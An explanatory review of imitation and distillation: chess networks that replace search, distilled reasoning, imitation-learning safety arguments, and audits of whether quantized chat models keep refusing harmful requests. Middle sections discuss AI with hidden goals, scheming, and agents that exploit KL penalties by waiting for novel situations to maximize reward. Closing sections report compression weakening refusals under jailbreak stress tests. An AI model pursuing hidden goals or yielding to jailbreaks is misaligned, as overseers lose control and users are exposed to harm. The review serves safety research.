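Chess is a natural test of whether one pass through a network can replace many steps of search. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million online games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimate for a given position and move. To play, a network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

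The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The table gives results from a tournament between programs and from 10,000 chess puzzles.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
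| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the reference) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100% |

By the usual rating formula, a 412-point gap means the largest network would score about 9% against its reference. The researchers also measured fidelity directly in smaller experiments. A 9-million-parameter network trained on a tenth of the games chose Stockfish's top move in about 63% of test positions, though some of its other choices were equally good.

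Strong players who reviewed the games found that the network usually lost to other programs because of a single tactical blunder. Two other faults had simpler causes, and better inputs and labels could fix them without any search. The network received the current board but not the earlier moves, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The training data also gave every forced win a value of 100%, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game.

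Later work narrowed the gap by improving the network. Monroe and colleagues built a 191-million-parameter network whose design follows the geometry of the board. It was rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the older network, and used about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move. But differences of this size depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the older networks by their games against Stockfish, and gives the 136-million-parameter network a higher rating than the 270-million-parameter one, 2584 to 2505.

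Accuracy on forced checkmates falls as the problem gets deeper. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found that the newer network solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. A shortage of sequential steps would produce this decline, but training accounts for part of it. A short period of self-play without search raised accuracy on mates in four from 77% to about 81%, with no extra layers. On 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the winning move was its second choice.

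Miłosz and colleagues also point out that copying a searching player is a poor way to learn to play without search. Search results are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and such a player reaches different positions than one that can. Yet their self-play training added at most about 17 rating points.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), running 100,000 searches per move raised one network's rating from 1,658 to 3,251. A much smaller student distilled from that network rated 2,873 with the same number of searches, which made it far stronger than its teacher playing without search.

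This evidence covers only what networks of practical size have learned so far. It doesn't prove that a network without search can never match Stockfish. A chessboard has a fixed size, so theorems about ever-longer inputs don't apply, and a lookup table could in principle play perfect chess, though it would be too large to build.

### Turning reasoning into direct answers

Researchers have also tried to train language models to skip their written reasoning. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu et al., 2024) takes its title from psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thought (System 2) and fast, automatic thought (System 1). Yu and colleagues had a model answer unlabelled questions several times using a slow method, kept the questions on which its answers agreed, and trained the model to give those answers directly.

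Distillation worked for three slow methods. One removes biased or irrelevant material from a prompt before answering, another rephrases the question, and the third splits the evaluation of a text into parts and merges the results. Some distilled models did better than the slow method. Distillation failed on complex mathematics that needed a chain of thought. A plausible explanation is that the successful methods mainly tidy the input or divide the work, while each line of a mathematical solution may depend on the one before.

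Gradually removing the written steps works better on some problems. Yuntian Deng and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 and used it to teach models multiplication. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied it on simpler tasks, such as finding the remainder when the sum of up to 25 numbers is divided by n. Training on answers alone failed, but training with written steps succeeded. After the steps were gradually removed, a four-layer network was often still right more than 95% of the time, and sometimes one layer was enough.

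A network with one layer can't be working through 25 steps in order, so it must have learned a parallel shortcut. Widening the networks helped more than adding layers, which also suggests a shortcut. Remainders after division by 11 or 13 were harder to learn than remainders after division by 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that networks benefit from splitting a task into smaller ones. The remainder for 15, for example, follows from the remainders for 3 and 5.

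When the test numbers came from a different distribution than the training numbers, the networks that answered directly were much less likely to succeed than the networks that wrote out their steps, and accuracy fell as training removed more of the steps. A fast copy can therefore match its reference on familiar inputs without having learned the same procedure.

Exact copying is possible in at least one simplified case. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer trained on written steps can learn to tell whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It can then answer correctly for every input without writing any steps. Learning this from answers alone is computationally hard, so written steps can help train a fast policy even if it won't use them itself.

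No training method raises the limit that a policy's computation sets on how well it can do a task. He et al. note that a model distilled to answer in one pass has the same limit as any other one-pass model. Feeding hidden vectors instead of words back into the network overcomes this limit only if the number of repetitions grows with the input. *Program Distillation* (2026) turns a model's reasoning into ordinary programs, which run without the model and can loop as many times as the input requires.

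### When distillation is cheap

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives a formal account of how much data a copy needs. The person making the copy has full access to a source model f, including its weights, and receives random examples x from an unknown distribution. The task is to find a model g, from a chosen class of simpler models, that makes this error small:

error = P[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

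For policies that always take their top choice, this is the expected flip rate. Ordinary learning is harder because the learner has only f's outputs on the examples, not f itself.

One theorem applies when the simpler class can match every source model as closely as desired, given enough examples. In that case, on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however large the two classes of models are. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 300. Exposing one particular bad copy takes roughly as many examples, since a copy that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 random checks.

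The theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find the copy, and the search could take an impractical amount of computation. Boix-Adserà gives an efficient method for one case, where a network has in effect learned a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests. If simple weighted sums of the network's internal activations reveal the results of those tests, an algorithm can recover the tree in a reasonable time. When the simpler class can't match the source, even finding the best approximation may take many examples.

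What the student copies from the teacher also affects how many examples distillation takes. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) proves, for the hidden-subset problem, that distilling from the finished teacher in one go takes more examples than distilling in stages, starting with the teacher's first layer.

### Which behaviour a cheap policy can copy

A policy with few sequential steps can copy a reference whose answers depend on things the policy can work out in parallel, such as counts, sums and familiar patterns. He et al. expect classifying requests, routing them and extracting details from text to fit this description. A slow reference may also be easy to copy if most of its steps were unnecessary, because training can shorten the reasoning until only the steps that depend on earlier ones remain.

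If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a policy limited to a fixed number of steps can't copy a reference that works through an ever-longer chain of steps, like the cup moves. A policy can still copy such a reference with less computation if it keeps the steps and does less work in each one. Quantization does this, and so does a small student that writes out its reasoning. Speculative decoding also avoids the limit because it still produces the text in sequence. Policies that save time by answering at once are most at risk, and tests on short problems can miss the failure. In He and colleagues' experiments, an eight-layer network without written steps solved 89% of 64-move problems, although it could follow only about the first 110 moves of a longer list.

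## What should an imitator do when it cannot match its reference?

An imitator that lacks the computation, physical ability or information to match its reference still has to act. The closest match it can achieve is sometimes useless or harmful, although choosing it sounds cautious because the main safety argument for imitation depends on a close match.

### The safety case for a copy

In *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main advantage is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do. For example, it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would in its place. The user doesn't have to be very good at the task, because the copycat could imitate a person helped by other AI systems.

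Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and easy to tell apart from a human.
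4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

They contrast imitators with agents trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible over the long term, which they do consider dangerous.

The argument requires only that the copy's errors are not of this extreme kind, so a flip rate of 5% would not refute it. Its reliance on what people have done so far is a weaker point. No human has had a realistic chance of total control, so history provides little evidence of what a faithful copy of a human would do with one.

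### Could a copied planner have its own goals?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger questions whether the errors would be mild. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model trained to predict them should learn something close to a planning process, but probably not exactly the one people use. For example, a person might plan only a certain number of steps ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. The model could then have goals of its own and might seek power to achieve them.

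Cohen and Hutter restate this as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a model that prefers simple explanations would learn the wrong one. They reply that the training data rule out the wrong explanation, because optimal planning, in the dangerous sense, includes taking over the world to be sure of success, and nothing in the data looks like that. Even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from such planning. A model that predicted human planning in most situations and unlimited planning in a few would also be more complicated than one that always predicted human planning. If the right explanation is only a small change away from the wrong one, they expect training to make that change.

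This reply works best for a model that has seen plenty of data and finished learning from it. A network might learn to plan before it learns how limited human planning is, and a small student model might never have the capacity to learn those limits. Neither side reports an experiment that would settle the matter. Krueger isn't sure how serious the problem is, and he concedes that mistakes in copying a human may be relatively harmless.

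### The robot that can only stack slowly

Christiano's own objection is that machines and people have different abilities, so a realistic machine often can't copy a person exactly, because of either fixed limits on computation or physical limits. In his example, a human stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the human does.

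There are three possible results: a fast success, a slow success and a failure. The human's probabilities are p = (0.95, 0, 0.05). A robot that always fails has q = (0, 0, 1), so

KL(q‖p) = 1 × ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats

TV(p, q) = ½(0.95 + 0 + 0.95) = 0.95

A robot that always succeeds slowly has q = (0, 1, 0). Its reverse KL is infinite, because the human never stacks slowly, and its total variation is ½(0.95 + 1 + 0.05) = 1. By both measures, the robot that never stacks anything is the better imitator. Forward KL is infinite for any robot that never stacks quickly, so it can't be used to rank these two.

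The table adds a robot that stacks the blocks slowly as often as the human stacks them quickly. The last two columns are based only on whether the blocks end up stacked.

| Robot | Total variation | Reverse KL | Total variation, results only | Reverse KL, results only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always fails | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Slow success 95%, failure 5% | 0.95 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
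| Always succeeds slowly | 1 | infinite | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Total variation is less perverse than Christiano's discussion suggests. It is 0.95 for every robot that succeeds slowly up to 95% of the time, so the sensible robot in the middle row scores the same as one that always fails.

Reverse KL does favour failure, and the reason is general. Let A be the set of actions that the imitator can perform, p(A) the total probability that the reference gives them, and p_A the reference's probabilities on A rescaled to sum to 1. For any imitator limited to A,

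KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_A) − ln p(A)

The last term is the same for every such imitator, so the best one copies p_A exactly. It keeps the reference's proportions among the actions it can perform, however rare those actions were. If the human stacked slowly once in 1,000 attempts, the best robot by this measure would still fail 98% of the time.

A robot that always fails is still imitating the human in a narrow sense, because the human sometimes fails too. But a perfect imitator would also match how often the human does each thing, and a limited one may not. Failing to stack blocks does little damage, but a car that could copy its driver's rare collisions and not the driver's quick braking would be dangerous.

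### Matching results instead of actions

The paradox disappears if the measure excludes how the blocks were stacked, as the last two columns of the table show. The slow robot that succeeds 95% of the time then matches the human perfectly, and the robot that always fails is the worst of the three.

Matching results instead of actions gives up the promise that the machine does nothing its user wouldn't do. Slow stacking is harmless, but a measure that counts only finished stacks would give the same score to a robot that knocked over a lamp each time. Someone has to list the side effects that count, and the measure won't constrain any that are left out. Merging several actions into one category can reduce total variation but never increase it, so a perfect match on results puts no limit on the mismatch in actions. In this example, that mismatch is at least 0.95 for any robot that can't stack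 quickly.

Christiano concludes that the right way to emulate the human is to do something the human never does, so he thinks people should not even want the copycat's guarantee to hold literally.

### What each direction of KL gets wrong

For a limited imitator, the choice between forward and reverse KL determines what kind of error to expect.

Suppose an expert driver approaches an obstacle and goes left 49% of the time, right 49% and straight ahead 2%. A very limited student can learn only one of two policies, and the table gives each policy's mismatch in nats.

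| Student's policy (left, straight, right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL selects the even policy because that policy covers both of the expert's usual choices, but a student following it drives at the obstacle a third of the time. Reverse KL selects the policy that nearly always goes left. A student following that policy drives at the obstacle no more often than the expert does, but it almost never goes right.

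Reverse KL is therefore safer when an unusual action could be dangerous, but a poor choice when the reference's rare actions are important. For example, if an assistant asks for confirmation before 5% of its actions, a copy could stop asking altogether and still have a reverse KL of only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats.

Training on recorded human behaviour usually minimises forward KL, because the records contain the human's choices but not the probabilities the human would have given to other actions. If an imitator gives 1% probability to an action the human never takes, and otherwise matches the human, its forward KL is only 0.01 nats but its reverse KL is infinite. Low error on human demonstrations is therefore weak evidence for the safety case, which depends on what the imitator never does.

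### Copying an expert who knows more

A student can also fail because the expert acts on information that the student doesn't have. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference in behaviour the imitation gap. Because of this gap, a policy that closely copies an excellent expert can perform worse than one that ignores the expert.

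In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first has a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error, and opening it earns a reward of 1. Of the other three, one earns 2 and the others cost 2 each, and the good door changes at random every round. The expert knows which door is good and always opens it. The student can't know, so it learns to choose among the three at random, for an average reward of

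(2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67

An agent without the expert's knowledge does best by entering the code every time, which earns a reward of 1. As with slow stacking, the reference never does this.

Weihs and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation training produces this averaging in general. If many situations s look the same to the student, which sees only an observation o, the policy with the lowest forward KL is

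π_student(a | o) = E[π_expert(a | s) | s looks like o]

Minimizing reverse KL hardly helps. If the expert gives the good door a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the student with the lowest average reverse KL would still choose one of the three uncoded doors 93% of the time, because no measure of mismatch can give the student the information it lacks.

In a second example, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert sees the goal and walks straight to it. A student with short sight learns to step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. In a corridor that extends 10 squares each way, a student that sees one square ahead would need an average of 81 steps to see an end, while an agent that kept going in one direction would need 9. When Weihs and colleagues trained students on a two-dimensional version, the students performed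 almost optimally if their teachers saw exactly as far as they did, but much worse if their teachers saw even slightly further.

Their remedy, ADVISOR, has the student copy the expert only where copying is possible. During training, an auxiliary policy tries to imitate the expert from the student's observations alone. In each situation, the imitation objective gets the weight

w = exp(−α × mismatch between expert and auxiliary policy)

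and reward-based learning gets 1 − w. Where the auxiliary policy predicts the expert well, w is close to 1. At the doors, the mismatch is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, so with α = 4 the weight would fall to 0.012 and the student would learn almost entirely from reward.

On the door task, the best ADVISOR variant earned the full reward of 1. Pure imitation earned −0.59, and pure reinforcement learning earned 0 because it never found the code. Combining the two in the usual ways earned −0.17, worse than reinforcement learning alone. ADVISOR's gains were smaller in simulated homes, where agents had to travel to a given point or find a type of object.

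| Training | Reached the point | Found the object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Fixed mixture of the two | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 88.2% | 29.9% |

By the end of training, pure reinforcement learning was slightly better than ADVISOR at finding objects, although ADVISOR had found twice as many after a tenth of the training. Weihs and colleagues designed some of the tasks to show the imitation gap, and most of the tasks involve navigation, where a program can easily calculate the expert's route. ADVISOR also needs a reward, and its safety depends on whether that reward measures the right thing.

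### Maximizing a rating

Christiano's first remedy for the stacking problem has the same weakness. He suggests that a machine that can't copy the human could instead maximize something, such as the result the human seems to want or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably prefer slow stacking to constant failure. He calls this a sensible response and the only one researchers really understood at the time, but he wants to avoid some of the problems of maximization.

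The usual way to limit those problems is to penalise the machine for departing from a trusted base policy π₀. Training then maximizes the average rating R minus β times KL(π‖π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy:

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximising the penalised rating is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to π*, the base policy reshaped by the ratings. The machine is still imitating, but its target is now π*.

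Suppose a robot's base policy succeeds 0.1% of the time, by stacking slowly, and fails the other 99.9%, with success rated 1 and failure rated 0. The robot would succeed 13% of the time with β = 0.2 and 96% of the time with β = 0.1. A base policy that copied the human's abilities perfectly would be useless here, because it would never stack slowly, and multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

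The formula amplifies the rater's mistakes in the same way. Suppose the robot can also take a harmful action that the rater wrongly scores at 2, and the base policy takes it once in a million attempts. With β = 0.1, the trained robot would take it about 95% of the time.

The penalty is also less protective if the base policy is an imperfect copy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a simple proof in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If the trusted human never takes some action but the imitator takes it with a tiny probability, an agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its reverse KL from the human is infinite.

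Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that keeps every explanation of human behaviour that fits its data and gives simpler ones more weight. In an unprecedented situation, it still gives some weight to the possibility that the human would start maximizing reward, because that is a simple hypothesis. An agent can therefore wait for such a situation and then maximize reward while incurring only a moderate penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the new situation, and it grows extremely slowly with more training data.

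Limiting total variation would be worse even with a perfect imitator, because an agent could stay within the limit and still sometimes do things the human never does. Cohen and his co-authors also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, and found that it exploited the probability its base model still assigned to simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say current systems are too weak to show the full problem.

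### Meeting halfway

Christiano's other remedy, proposed in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to change the reference by having the human perform the task in a way that the machine can copy. For the blocks, the human would stack more slowly. If both then took 10 seconds and failed equally often, every measure of mismatch would be zero, but each stack would take 7 seconds longer.

Christiano sets this up as a game with three players. The human must always complete the task, but tries to look like the machine while doing it. The machine tries only to look like the human. An evaluator, also an AI system, tries to tell them apart. Only the human searches for ways to achieve results in the outside world, so he considers a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely than under maximization. A capable evaluator would also recognise a catastrophic action as one the human wouldn't take.

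*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of his posts, gives an example from a video game. The human sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do, and the evaluator learns that whoever collects a star must be human. The machine then chases stars and may score very few points, even if it could otherwise score as well as the human. Under the new rules, the human notices this and stops collecting stars, so the evaluator has to find another difference. After enough rounds, both should be able to play in any of the remaining ways.

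The method fails when the human and the machine have no way of doing the task in common. For example, if the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, each can reach the destination, but not by the same way of moving. More exactly, the method fails if the evaluator can divide the ways of doing the task into a human-looking group and a machine-looking group such that neither player can learn to succeed by the other's methods. Christiano suggests giving the human tools that narrow the difference, such as a game character that moves to any point the human selects.

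The human also has to understand the evaluator well enough to know what distinguishes them from the imitator. This is manageable for a rule about stars, but Christiano expects it to be much harder in general. He proposes involving a human only occasionally, at random or when another system flags a possible error. Any protection depends on the evaluator being able to detect the differences that matter, and it is weaker if the game stops while the evaluator can still tell the players apart. Christiano's posts contain no experiments, but he notes that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks and demonstrations that their systems can copy.

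### Asking the reference

An imitator can also defer to its reference when it doesn't know what the reference would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the human with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and asks the other 30% of the time.

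If an event would be unlikely with the human acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting also has a proven upper limit. The imitator asks the human less and less often as it learns. In a toy simulation, it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked the human about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

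This comes closest to a formal version of the safety case, but the proof assumes that the human's true policy is among the imitator's candidate models. The general method also needs too much computation to run without approximation. It doesn't solve the stacking problem, because it assumes that the machine can perform any action the human can.

### Would a small or fast program have room for hidden goals?

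Even an imitator that matches its reference throughout training might copy accurately only to stay in use, then pursue a different goal when circumstances change. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asks whether a preference for small programs would prevent this. He considers the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a given problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy. If a circuit with a hidden goal first computes that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that step and just predict.

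Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about neural networks. To imitate a human during training, a network with a hidden goal must contain a part that predicts what the human would do. The part with the goal only has to approve the prediction every time, which "a rock could do". They expect training to replace that part with a constant or use its weights for something more useful, although they admit that this depends on the network's architecture.

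Christiano's intuition is hard to prove. The hidden goal could be mixed in with the useful computation, or even deliberately scrambled cryptographically, and then no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit. He also doubts that the question has much direct practical importance, because nearly all realistic training favours programs with short descriptions, which can still take a long time to run.

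Evan Hubinger, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), argues that even the smallest circuit could be deceptive:

1. Take a set of tasks that the smallest circuit solves by searching for a good policy and then running it. Learning to classify images from a set of examples might be one of them.
2. Suppose that for one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single larger one. The smallest circuit for it performs the same search, so it will sometimes run the deceptive policy.

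The selection for efficiency applies to the search but not to the policies it finds.

A commenter on the post objected that the fastest program would have the right policies built in and so would not search. Hubinger replied that for a large enough set of tasks, such as finding the minimum of any convex function, storing the answers would be less efficient than searching for them. The commenter accepted this for an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected direct rules of thumb to be faster than a general search. Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses nothing specific to deception and would work for any property of a circuit. It therefore shows that the danger carries over from a set of tasks to a single task, but not that the danger exists.

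Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* estimates how strong the pressure for speed might be. In its example, a network can take up to 10,000 sequential steps per input and uses ten of them, about 0.1% of its computation, to decide to behave well for the sake of a hidden goal. The hidden goal might be simpler to represent than the intended one, but Carlsmith puts that saving at no more than 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. On these figures, the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters, which counts against hidden goals. However, he calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could easily be lost among other influences on training, such as when it stops.

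Among fast policies, these arguments apply best to a student that learns from scratch under a tight limit on computation. Quantization doesn't search for the smallest program that does the job, so the arguments give no reason to expect a 4-bit copy to lose a hidden goal that the original had.

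## Do quantized and pruned chat models still refuse the same requests?

Before releasing a chat model, developers test whether it refuses harmful requests, but many people then run a 4-bit copy on a laptop or phone. Many of these copies refuse about as often as the original. Others refuse far less often, a few refuse more often, and the usual quality scores don't show which ones have changed.

### Why refusal might be fragile

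Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites earlier evidence that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. If the tokens that open a refusal and an answer are nearly equally likely, rounding can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the reply follows from that token.

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network. Kaya cites evidence that a single direction in a model's activations, or one pattern of internal values, largely determines whether the model refuses. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, describe models in which removing a small number of neurons substantially weakens safe behaviour. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports on copying weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Refusal came mainly from the MLP layers, which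 process each token separately, near the middle of the network. Copying more of these layers sometimes made a model refuse less, so the effects of separate changes don't add up.

Ordinary quantization does not necessarily weaken refusal. It makes small changes throughout the network instead of removing a few chosen parts, and the model may favour refusing a plainly harmful request by a wide margin. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that the refusal direction was almost the same in every quantized build checked as in the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. However, some of those builds no longer refused many of the requests that the original had refused.

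### Audits that disagree

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that all four quantization methods it tested made two models less safe. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization by three of the methods, using harmless tuning data, it complied with 17 to 42%. But those three methods also retrain the model, and even slight retraining can weaken refusal at full precision. The fourth method, AWQ, does not retrain the model. Under the sampling settings used to test AWQ, compliance rose from 29.8% to 42.4% in Llama and from 9.4% to 17.9% in Gemma. Rounding alone therefore seems to have weakened refusal less, but still substantially.

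Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found no general loss of safety in about 322,000 responses from nine models. With 4-bit weights, the share of harmful requests that succeeded stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, where the share rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

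The safest method also depends on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists label answers to 1,067 difficult prompts. They judged 90.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers safe before quantization, 90.8% with a 4-bit method called QUIK, and 78.8% with a 2-bit method called QUIP#. When a language model did the labelling, QUIK again left Llama's share of safe answers unchanged but lowered Mistral-7B's from 84.8% to 76.4%. AWQ lowered Llama's share by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 1.7.

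Compressing the KV cache can also weaken refusal. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* and found that no number of bits was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

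In June 2026, Kadadekar audited 45 quantized builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters to test whether builds that maintain quality also maintain refusals. In nine builds, quality improved or stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. A tenth build nearly met both conditions. In the worst case, a 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the score for similarity to reference texts rose by 8.5 points while refusals fell by 68 points.

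The table shows the results by format. Names beginning with Q are formats for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The digit after the Q is the nominal number of bits. The third column gives the largest change in refusals, in percentage points, when another language model labelled the replies.

| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusals | Builds with good quality but far fewer refusals |
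| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 2, including the near miss |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

Kaya summarises this audit as finding changes of up to 57 points, which is correct for the labelling model's verdicts and comes from an AWQ build. The 68-point fall comes from the audit's direct measure of refusal. The choice of measure matters because text matching and the labelling model gave refusal rates 65 points apart for one build of Mistral-7B. The Q3_K_S build in the last column qualifies only by the direct measure, since the labelling model's verdicts show no change above 8.2 points in that format. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses are more certain because both measures show them, and using a second labelling model, Claude Sonnet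 4, did not change the category of any of the ten builds. No human checked the labels.

The relationship between quality and safety varied by model. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and every pair was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others.

### Shift and churn

An audit can also mislead by counting every changed answer as damage. For N prompts, let b be the number on which only the original complied and c the number on which only the copy did. Then

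shift = (c − b)/N

churn = (b + c)/N

The shift is the change in the overall compliance rate. Churn is a flip rate for whole replies, and it can be high even when the shift is zero.

Kaya measured both in November 2026 on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In each test, the original and the copy received the same prompts and used greedy decoding. An 8-bit build served as a comparison because it predicts text almost exactly as well as the original. The table shows results for 562 harmful requests designed to stress-test refusals. Shifts are in percentage points, and a positive shift means the copy gave more harmful replies than the original.

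| Model | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts differs reliably from zero, even though labels changed for 3 to 10% of prompts. Rerunning the original models on 100 prompts gave identical text every time, so the software did not cause these changes. Kaya attributes them to replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

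The two 4-bit builds with about 18% churn differed in their net change. In Llama-3.2-3B, 52 replies became harmful and 52 stopped being harmful. In Qwen2.5-3B, 68 became harmful and only 33 stopped. If quantization had no net effect, each change would be like a coin toss, and 101 tosses would split this unevenly less than once in 1,000 tries.

Even an uncompressed model does not always refuse the same requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran four uncompressed models on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. Between 18% and 28% of prompts produced a refusal in some runs and compliance in others.

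In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to six models and to 24 quantized or lightly pruned copies. They conclude that compression systematically weakens safety, and emphasise the refusals that each copy lost. Some copies also gained refusals, which can be counted by subtracting the lost refusals from all the changed answers. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B changed 21 answers and lost 5 refusals, so it gained 16 and refused 11 more prompts than the original. Mistral-7B's 4-bit copy lost 9 and gained 9. Overall, 12 copies refused more often than their originals, 6 less often and 6 equally often. Small differences in either direction mean little, because the refusal detector was crude and counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal.

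A compressed model that answers a request the original refused can do harm, even if it also refuses a request the original answered. But when the original's answers vary this much between runs, one changed answer is poor evidence that compression caused a problem.

### Two 4-bit models, two directions

The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the requests in the stress test, against 18.0% for the original, an increase of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.8). Kaya also labelled 800 replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written them, and estimated an increase of 19.4 points for the 4-bit build (interval 6 to 33). The labelling model had tended to miss replies that reached the length limit soon after they began to comply. Both estimates show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

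Without the added pressure, the original Qwen2.5-3B complied with 9 of the same 562 requests (1.6%), and its 4-bit build complied with 24 (4.3%).

The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals, without the extra pressure of the stress test. This time Llama-3.2-3B changed. The original complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points before rounding. Its 8-bit build showed no reliable change. Qwen2.5-3B's small decrease was not statistically significant, and neither was Qwen3-4B's 3.8-point increase after correction for multiple tests.

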